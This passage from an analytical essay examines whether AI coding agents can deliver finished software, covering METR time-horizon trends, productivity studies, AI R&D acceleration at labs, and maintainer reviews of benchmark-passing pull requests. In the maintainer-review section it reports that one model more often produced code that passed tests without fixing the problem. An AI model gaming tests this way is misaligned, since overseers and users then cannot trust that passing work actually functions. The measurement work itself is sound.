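The individual horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Increases by the same multiple may not be equally hard, though, since Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours.

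Optimists have a reason to expect the pace to hold or even rise, which is that AI now helps to build its successors. METR studied this at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own part in the research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.)

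### Teaching the later stages

Models that can complete longer coding tasks will close the last-mile gap only if they also improve at the work that comes after the code is written. Optimists argue that, for much of this later work, AI companies can build the automatic checks that reinforcement learning needs. A company can train a model to review code by planting a known fault in working code and rewarding the model for finding it. It can train a model to run a service by starting a copy of the service, sending in 60,000 invoices and checking whether the server stays up. For maintenance, it can give the model an old version of an open-source project and grade the model's changes with tests from later versions.

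Training of this kind could fix most of the problems with the invoice export, but it could not supply the agent with the fact that this accountant wanted quarterly tax totals.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, provides some support for the view that companies can speed up progress in the areas they target. It found that progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have targeted and where results can be checked automatically. Epoch also warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. The argument that better models will close the gap is therefore strongest for testing, debugging and operations. For review, it applies to finding faults that someone can plant, but not to the maintainer's decision about whether a feature belongs in the product.

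### Reliability as a delay

The 80% horizon has grown at a very similar pace to the 50% horizon, and METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to do the same. If the trends stay parallel, models will eventually do a task of a given length reliably. This matters because a 50% success rate seems useless for software that customers depend on, and Karpathy's march of nines suggests that most of the work still remains at that point.

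If b is 1 in the formula above, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours and a 99% horizon of only 24 minutes. If all the horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon will reach 40 hours in about seven months and the 99% horizon in about two years.

These delays depend heavily on how steep the curve is. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and just over one hour for 80%, a ratio of nearly 14 rather than the four assumed in the example. It later corrected the 50% figure to about 12 hours. A curve as shallow as the first estimates implied would lengthen the same two waits to about 14 months and nearly four years. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon. METR says it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The parallel trends are therefore good evidence that agents are becoming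 more reliable on tasks of a given length, but any date for 99% is an extrapolation from much lower success rates.

### What feedback adds

METR's agents can test their own work, but nobody reviews their drafts and tells them what is wrong, as someone usually would in a workplace. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that an agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks is transformative for someone who checks each result and keeps only the good ones, but a disaster for a company that sends the output directly to customers.

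Suppose the first kind of user has a job that takes eight hours by hand, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds half the time and the user redoes the failed jobs from scratch, the average job takes 4.5 hours of human work. At 80% success, it takes 2.1 hours. This assumes that half an hour is enough to spot a bad result. The user would notice a crash in that time, but would need longer to find that a program puts a few amounts in the wrong column.

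Letting the agent try again helps only with tasks it sometimes passes, and for GPT-5 those were only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it passes those half the time, three attempts raise the overall success rate from 50% to 62.5%, compared with 87.5% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success. For the tasks it always fails, a person has to add something the agent lacks, such as a missing fact or a better plan.

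METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some direct evidence on people and agents working together. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This result counts human hours, so it is closer to labour share than any time horizon is. However, it comes from a pilot with a single task, and participants always knew whether they were making progress because running time is easy to measure.

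### Rewriting instead of maintaining

The most radical argument for a closing gap is that much maintenance may become unnecessary. Teams maintain old code partly because replacing it is expensive. If an agent can write a replacement overnight, a team could keep a description of what the software should do, discard the code whenever it becomes hard to work with, and have the agent write it again. It would matter much less whether a programmer could understand the code two years later. The isolated patches that agents leave in large codebases would last only until the next rewrite. Brooks made a milder proposal in 1975, telling teams to plan to throw their first version away because they would end up doing so anyway.

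Whether it saves time to have an agent rewrite a program instead of changing the old code depends on how long the result takes to check, as well as to write. Suppose a change to the invoicing program takes six hours, most of them spent working out how the old code behaves. No one would spend 40 hours rewriting the program by hand instead. But if an agent can do the rewrite with one hour of supervision, the rewrite is faster as long as the team can confirm in less than five hours that the new version still does everything customers rely on. A faster agent can save at most that one hour of supervision, so any further savings have to come from faster checking.

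The team can automate some of that checking by running the old and new programs on last year's invoices and comparing the files. A machine can then grade the rewrite, and agents are improving fastest at tasks that machines can grade. The method works less well where the old program is wrong. If it has been putting amounts in the wrong column, the agent will score better by repeating the mistake.

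Old code also contains fixes whose reasons nobody recorded. One odd-looking line may be there only because of a client called Harris, Cole & Sons, and a rewrite from the written description will lose it unless a test or a saved invoice includes that client. This is another case of unwritten knowledge, but some of it is in the code the team is about to delete.

Other maintenance would remain even if rewriting were free and perfect. Someone has to notice that the tax office has changed its rules and decide what the export should do now. Customers' stored data has to survive each replacement, and their accountants' programs must still be able to read the exported files. Replacing old code could remove much of the work of understanding and tidying it, but the team would then have to maintain its description of the software and its tests as carefully as it used to maintain the code.

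### Judgement without quick feedback

The main objection to the optimists' case is that nearly all the measured progress is on self-contained tasks that a program can grade. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its November 2026 update therefore included work that depends on judgement, chosen for its relevance to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

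Neither task involves delivering software to customers. But designing an evaluation is somewhat like designing a product, because someone has to decide what is worth building before a test can show whether it works.

The same split appears within single models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In an evaluation published in November, METR (2026) called the later Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

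Models also fall short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures internally at 80% success.

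Optimists reply that supposed limits of this sort tend to fall within a year or two. In 2023 the best models struggled with software tasks that take a person more than a few minutes, and by the end of 2025 they completed about half of those that take five hours. METR has also found that task horizons grow exponentially in other domains, although from different starting levels. Models have even improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal's harsher summary is that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Either way, a design can be close to acceptable and still be one that METR's staff would not use.

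That record is a good reason not to treat any present weakness as permanent. It is weaker evidence of how quickly weaknesses will disappear, because the limits that fell fastest were on tasks that can be graded automatically. The evidence on evaluation design covers one year of improvement on a coarse scale, which is too little to estimate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster who applies the 3.6-month doubling time to product decisions as well as code assumes that judgement improves at the same rate, which no one has yet measured.

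## The view that the work shifts to people

Some economists expect the last-mile gap to change rather than stay as it is or simply close, because speeding up one stage of production sends more work to the next. If an agent can build ten versions of the invoice export in an afternoon, someone still has to decide which one the accountant needs, check that it keeps each firm's invoices private, and approve its release. On this view, programmers will spend less time writing code and more time choosing, checking and approving it, and their attention will limit how much software a team can deliver.

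If this view is right, researchers should find that AI increases the amount of code a lot, the number of pull requests less, and the number of releases least. Pass-through is the percentage increase in software delivered divided by the percentage increase in code written. If a team writes 100% more code and delivers 25% more software, its pass-through is 25%.

### An old idea about production

The economist Michael Kremer gave the idea its best-known form in 1993, in "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development". The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although thousands of other parts worked. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. If workers do four tasks perfectly and the fifth at half the proper quality, the product still loses half its value.

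Charles Jones later used the term "weak link" for a stage of production that limits total output however fast the other stages become. His 2026 paper on AI gives an upper limit on the gain in output, which Demirer and colleagues restate. If AI fully automates tasks that account for a share s of spending, output rises to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level. This has the same form as Amdahl's law, so Brooks's one-sixth for coding again gives a limit of 1.2 times. "O-Ring Automation" (2026), by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, also studies how automating one task in a chain affects the others.

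Jones's limit depends on an assumption about how easily one kind of work can substitute for another. Extra work by an agent can sometimes save human effort, for example when the agent writes a clear summary that makes a change easier to review.

### The arithmetic of one stage

Economists often describe a stage that combines two inputs with this formula:

Y = [aX^r + (1 − a)H^r]^(1/r)

Here X is the code that arrives at the stage, H is the effort people put into reviewing it and deciding what to do with it, and Y is the stage's output. All three equal 1 before AI arrives. The weight a describes how much the stage depends on code. If a is 0.5, a 1% increase in either input initially raises output by about 0.5%.

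The number r describes how well the inputs replace each other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 0.25 means that if reviewers' time became 10% more expensive relative to code, a team minimizing its costs would raise its ratio of code to review by only about 2.5%. The inputs are then strong complements, meaning each is of little use without the other.

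Suppose a is 0.5 and the elasticity is 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. AI now produces 2.8 times as much code, while human effort stays the same:

1. 2.8^(−3) is about 0.046, and half of that is 0.023.
2. Human effort contributes 0.5 × 1^(−3), or 0.5, so the sum in the brackets is 0.523.
3. 0.523^(−1/3) is about 1.24.

So 2.8 times as much code gives 1.24 times the output. With unlimited code, the first term shrinks to zero and output reaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so the increase to 2.8 times already provides nearly all the possible gain. These inputs are illustrative. The 2.8 matches an increase in commits that Demirer and colleagues measured, but the weight of 0.5 is a round number chosen for simplicity.

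The result depends heavily on the elasticity, especially for very large amounts of code:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 2.8 times the code | Output with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.60 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.67 | No limit |

At 2.8 times the code, the most and least pessimistic rows differ by about a third. With unlimited code, the gain is capped at 26% in one row and has no limit in another. A forecaster could therefore choose the wrong elasticity, match today's data fairly well, and still be badly wrong about what much better coding agents will do.

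Holding human effort fixed also makes the limit look stricter than it is. If human effort rises by 10% while code rises to 2.8 times its old level, output reaches 1.36, which is more than unlimited code achieves alone. Programmers who no longer write code can supply some of that effort. If a team that used to divide its time equally between coding and reviewing now spends all of it on reviewing, human effort at the review stage doubles, and the limit rises from 1.26 to 2.52. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers will reallocate their time, but leave this out of their calculation because the full problem has no simple solution.

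The switch may be slow, because people who used to write code may not be able to do the work that is now scarce. A new programmer can't immediately replace the maintainer who knows the whole codebase or the customer who knows what the accountant wants.

### What developers did with the extra code

Demirer and colleagues looked for these effects in the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, across three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own computer, edit files while the developer watches and corrects them. Autonomous agents, such as the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, take a whole task and return a pull request.

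The researchers used a matched event study, which compares people before and after an event, in this case a developer's first recorded use of a tool, with similar people who did not experience it. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier and had opened a pull request on the corresponding date. Using the previous year reduced the risk that the comparison developers were also using AI undetected. The researchers measured how much each developer's weekly output changed from their own earlier average. Their preferred figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimentation had passed.

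Autocomplete raised commits by 36%, interactive agents by 109% and autonomous agents by 34%. The total increase was about 180%, to 2.8 times the original number. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by about 50% and releases by 30%, so the percentage gain in releases was about one-sixth of the gain in commits.

The 180% is a sum of separate estimates, not an increase the researchers observed in one group. The autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022, and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025. The sum for releases includes nothing for autonomous agents, because they could not publish releases themselves.

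The figures also average each developer's percentage change, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although their combined output rises by about 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so total code on GitHub must have grown by less than the headline figure.

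Demirer and colleagues estimated the change in releases from 2,800 Claude Code users, compared with 17,346 for commits. They had to exclude anyone who had published no release in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change needs a starting number above zero. If people who publish releases are also more active, part of the drop from commits to releases could come from comparing different people. But the study found the same decline from stage to stage at every level of earlier activity, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

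The results also differed by tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimated changes for users of GitHub's interactive agent and Codex were close to zero. Claude Code may have been better, or it may have attracted more skilled developers, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Did the tools cause the gains?

METR's trial of developer speed randomly assigned when programmers could use AI, but these developers chose their own tools. People may adopt an agent just as they begin a busy project, when they would have written more code anyway. To estimate this bias, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid GitHub account, had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different machines, was followed by a lasting increase of 23%, though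 Docker may have caused some of it.

Even if the whole 23% were bias, most of the 109% gain from interactive agents would remain. But the same agents increased releases by only 20%, so a modest bias could account for much of that gain. Demirer and colleagues report that the two products had much smaller effects than AI tools at every stage. Any remaining bias probably makes the increase in releases look too large, which would strengthen the argument that later stages hold output back.

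The study also covers only public code, which leaves out the private code that companies write. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers who cannot hire another reviewer when pull requests pile up.

### A chain of six stages

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues link six copies of the single stage, or five if writing code is the starting point. The chain runs from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. The output of each step becomes the input (X) to the next, where it needs more human effort.

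AI can make a person faster at a stage of the chain, as autocomplete does for typing, or it can produce the stage's output itself. In the model, that output counts only if a person has time to review it. If an agent opens 50 pull requests and the developer can check 20, only 20 count. Automation is complete only when nobody needs to check anything.

Autocomplete helps only with writing code, so its effects on later stages show how much of a gain passes through to them. The researchers assumed that every stage has the same weight and elasticity, and found that a weight of 0.75 on the incoming work and an elasticity of 0.25 best matched the autocomplete data. The table compares the measured gains with what the formula gives for those values, starting from the measured increase in lines of code.

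| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point | 741% | Starting point |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The model fits autocomplete fairly well, though partly because the researchers chose its two values to make it fit. With those values, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%.

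Interactive agents did much better than that at every stage. The last column shows the gains expected if the agents only wrote code. The measured gains were about twice as large for projects and releases, and about three times as large for files, commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the agents also helped with later stages, for example by summarising changes or pointing out what a reviewer should look at. This is evidence that people limit output, but also that the limit had already moved between 2022 and 2025.

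The elasticity of 0.25 comes from two numbers fitted to five data points from autocomplete users in 2022, and the researchers call the exercise suggestive. The figure is not a fixed property of software, and a forecaster who used it to cap the effect of agents in 2027 would be assuming that agents still do only what autocomplete did.

### More apps without more use

A GitHub release may be a minor update that nobody installs, so Demirer and colleagues also examined app stores, where they could count new products and see whether people used them.

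Apple's App Store had between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

Total use did not rise with the number of new apps. Between 2024 and 2025, the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level for Apple and Google and continued an earlier fall for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

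Perhaps many of the extra apps are little more than published demos. Building a first version now takes little work, but testing it, improving it and learning what users want still take a lot. The other explanation is that people have limited time to try new apps, so even good ones must share the same audience. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right. Better agents could help with unfinished apps, but they would not give people more time to try them.

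The researchers also considered whether users had switched to new apps that suited them better, which would be a benefit even if total use stayed level. They rejected this because a growing share of apps found almost no audience. But the number of apps that find an audience can rise even as their share falls. If the number of new Apple apps doubled while the proportion reaching 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching 10 ratings still rose by a third. An app that a firm builds for its own accountant might also save hours every month without ever receiving a rating.

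### Inside 718 companies

App stores and public code leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves or for business customers. Chen and Stratton observed more of it using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events, including code changes, assigned tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

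The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton used these differences in timing in a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes at firms that have adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that have not yet adopted it. If adopters complete 10% more tasks than before and the others complete 7% more, the estimated effect is about 3%. The method works only if both groups would have changed by similar amounts without AI. A firm that adopted early because it was already reorganising its engineering team would break that assumption.

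AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had small effects, of which only a 9% increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These increases are far smaller than those for individual GitHub users, largely because they are averages across everyone at a firm that adopted an agent, including people who seldom or never used it.

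To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted issues resolved in Jira, a program that many companies use to assign tasks. An issue counts as resolved once its code is running for users, so the measure includes review and release. They also counted "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically significant. The data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. Lines of code rose 30%, so pass-through is below about 40% and could be zero.

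If engineers were completing fewer but larger issues, the count could have hidden a real gain. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. Their check accounts for the size of the work but not its usefulness. Managers also plan how many issues a team takes on, so the count may rise only after they learn that the team can handle more.

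More direct evidence comes from code reviews, which took longer after firms adopted agents. Reviewers also left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton's model therefore allows AI to change the quality of code as well as its quantity.

The quality of agents' code matters because reviewers have limited time. Suppose a firm's reviewers have 100 hours a week and spend one hour on each of 100 pull requests. Agents raise the number of pull requests to 123 a week, and each takes 15% longer to review. The reviewers can now finish only 87 a week, so the queue grows by 36 a week. The firm would complete less software than before, even though every programmer had become faster. To stop the queue from growing, it would have to find more reviewers, review less carefully or write less code.

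Chen and Stratton found no detectable effect on employment either. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, which they measured from LinkedIn profiles. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so it doesn't rule out the loss of 27 engineering jobs at a firm with 200 engineers. This is good evidence against large firm-wide cuts by March 2026, but weak evidence that engineers' jobs were unaffected.

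### When AI reviews the code

These studies describe how people worked with the tools of 2025 and early 2026. Most of the firms had used agents for only a short time, and the GitHub study includes nobody who adopted one after December 2025. METR's estimate of the longest time horizon has since risen from about five hours to about a working week. Firms may also need time to adjust how they assign reviewers, plan projects and decide which changes to check carefully.

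The weak-link model implies that AI could increase output far more by helping with later stages. In the six-stage version, a tool that raised pull requests by 20% would increase releases by about as much as one that wrote unlimited lines of code. In the single-stage example, 2.8 times as much code gave 1.24 times the output. If AI also let each person review twice as much work in the same time, output would reach 2.27 times the original level.

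There are signs that better models do ease the limits. Among developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain in commits held steady for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Learning by the developers would probably have produced a more gradual rise. Demirer and his co-authors expect AI to address more of the bottlenecks as it improves, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

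How much of reviewers' work AI can take over depends on why people review code. An agent that finds missing commas and privacy flaws saves reviewers time. But a maintainer must also decide whether a feature belongs in the product, and a bank may want a named employee to approve any change to its payment software. The bank could let an agent do all the checking and still make that employee responsible. Review will barely limit output if the employee approves each change in a minute, but it will remain slow, however good the agent is, if the employee has to understand each change well enough to defend the decision.

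The economists' argument establishes that, as long as people do any essential stage, output cannot grow much faster than their capacity to do it. Once AI can do that stage without supervision, some other stage becomes the weak link. The model does not require the new weak link to involve people, so the argument does not establish that people will always have the scarce job.

### Speed inside the AI companies

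AI companies should be among the first places where these limits ease, because their staff use the newest models and know them well. But these companies produce better AI models as well as software, so their experience applies only partly to a firm that makes an invoicing program.

Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Google's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

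According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, DeepMind classed a pull request as autonomous if it involved fewer than three rounds of human instruction. AI completed 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of pull requests qualified as autonomous. The other 88% would include a pull request that an agent wrote entirely after a programmer typed three short instructions, as well as one where an engineer spent two days redesigning the agent's work. The 88% figure therefore shows that people were still involved in most changes, but it doesn't measure how many hours they spent or how much work remains for them.

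In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both this and the October finding could be true, though they seem to conflict. If each advance is harder than the last, a lab may need increasing help from AI to keep the same pace. AI's contribution may also have grown since the company collected its data. Still, an executive's description of what helped is weaker evidence than a measurement of pace, so the October finding deserves more weight until the company publishes newer figures.

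The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. METR's staff studied the company for 11 weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress had roughly doubled.

The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If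 the causes add up, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a survey of employees about their own speed. It argued that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. An index avoids those problems, but outsiders cannot fully check the new assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping its competitors.

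Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, although its public wording suggested otherwise. In August, it published a document saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

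Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code as before, so even if progress doubled, most of the increase in code would not have produced faster progress. But a doubling is well above the 1.26-fold increase that the single-stage example allows with unlimited code. Researchers may have moved their time from coding to other work, AI may have helped with that other work too, or code may replace other effort more easily than an elasticity of 0.25 implies. More computing power could also have raised output without more human effort, but Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

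The index also covers well-specified tasks, where a computer can score a new model within hours. A software firm can't score whether its customers need a feature in the same way, so it may gain less from the same agents. The amount of code AI wrote was a poor guide to speed even between the two AI companies. AI wrote most of the code at both, but DeepMind reported no significant acceleration.

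## Whether benchmark success holds up in real codebases

The three views of the last-mile gap lead to different readings of a high benchmark score. People who expect better models to close the gap treat a rising score as progress towards finished software, while those who expect the gap to last suspect that much of the passing code would fail a proper review. On the third view, that the work is shifting to people, the code may well be good enough, but reviewers still need time to confirm it. The most direct test is to have project maintainers review code that has passed a benchmark.

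### What maintainers would accept

METR tested this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Based on the counts for each model, 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests.

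The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, using private copies of their projects from the time of each issue. They knew that people had written some of the pull requests, but not which ones. They either accepted each one or requested changes, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. They could not run their projects' usual automatic checks. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier on the agents than a real one.

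Reviewers sometimes reject good code, so as a baseline, METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human fix passes the tests.

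Even after the adjustment, acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the pull requests that pass the tests.

The baseline is the least certain part of this calculation. It depends on about 32 acceptances out of 47, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. A raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore become an adjusted score anywhere between 42% and 62%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The comparison may also make the agents look worse than they are, because the human fixes were final versions, often written with the help of reviewers' comments, and a maintainer might have recognised some of them. But when METR used a more lenient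 standard, counting every pull request that maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to mergeable, about 85% of the human fixes qualified and the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed. Some was poorly written, for example wordy or inconsistent with the project's standards. Some broke other parts of the program. The most serious failures either did not fix the reported problem or introduced new bugs while fixing it. In the invoice export, the equivalents would be duplicating the existing export routine, breaking the receipts page, and splitting "Harris, Cole & Sons" across two columns, respectively.

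The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than 3.7 Sonnet's. However, on many problems where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote working fixes that maintainers rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

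That sequence gives some reason to expect the gap to close, because the failures became less serious as the models improved. METR also thinks that better instructions could fix many of the remaining quality problems, and does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. Each agent had one attempt and received no comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The study therefore measures how often an agent's first draft is ready to merge. An agent that receives brief criticism of that draft may write a much better second one.

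### Whether the difference is growing

If test scores rise faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, forecasts based on test scores will become more misleading each year. METR estimated that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error was 5.5 points, so a difference this large would appear about 8% of the time if the two were rising equally fast.

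The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of data, and five models are too few to establish a trend. It falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, if the sample includes only models that were the best available at release. The difference grew by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest but shrank by 12 in scikit-learn.

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each problem takes a person:

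| Model | 50% horizon, judged by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are much shorter than the ones METR publishes for the same models because they come from a different set of tasks. Most SWE-bench problems are also of similar length, so the fitted curves extend well beyond the data. METR is confident only that horizons are much longer when code is judged by tests than by maintainers. It could not tell whether the two horizons grow at different rates, since the 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to +2 months.

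### Harder tasks and the time to fix them

The human fixes in the March sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025). That study used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text while counting each emoji as a single character, even when the computer stores it as several.

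An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (± 19 points), close to what would be expected from its time horizon of about an hour. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one had a mistake in its main function that the developers' tests had missed.

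The estimates of the remaining work are more encouraging than "none out of 15" suggests. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request mergeable, a third of the time the original developer took. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 for those that had failed. On these figures, even a failed attempt was useful, because finishing it would take half an hour less than starting from nothing.

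The fixing times were rough guesses by METR's staff, who could see the human solution and did not maintain either project. They also exclude the time someone spends instructing the agent and waiting for it. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards. A small firm might accept an undocumented invoice export that stdlib-js's maintainers would send back, so the share of mergeable code depends on the project as well as the model.

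### Correct code that fails the tests

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are by rejecting solutions that work. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of an audit of 138 of its problems. It classed 35.5% of them as having tests that accepted only one way of writing a correct fix, and another 18.8% as having tests for behaviour that the description didn't specify.

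One of the benchmark problems whose tests check unrequested behaviour comes from SymPy, the algebra library. A developer had fixed three bugs in one function with a single pull request. The problem's description covers only one of those bugs, but its tests check all three, so an agent that fixes only the described bug will fail.

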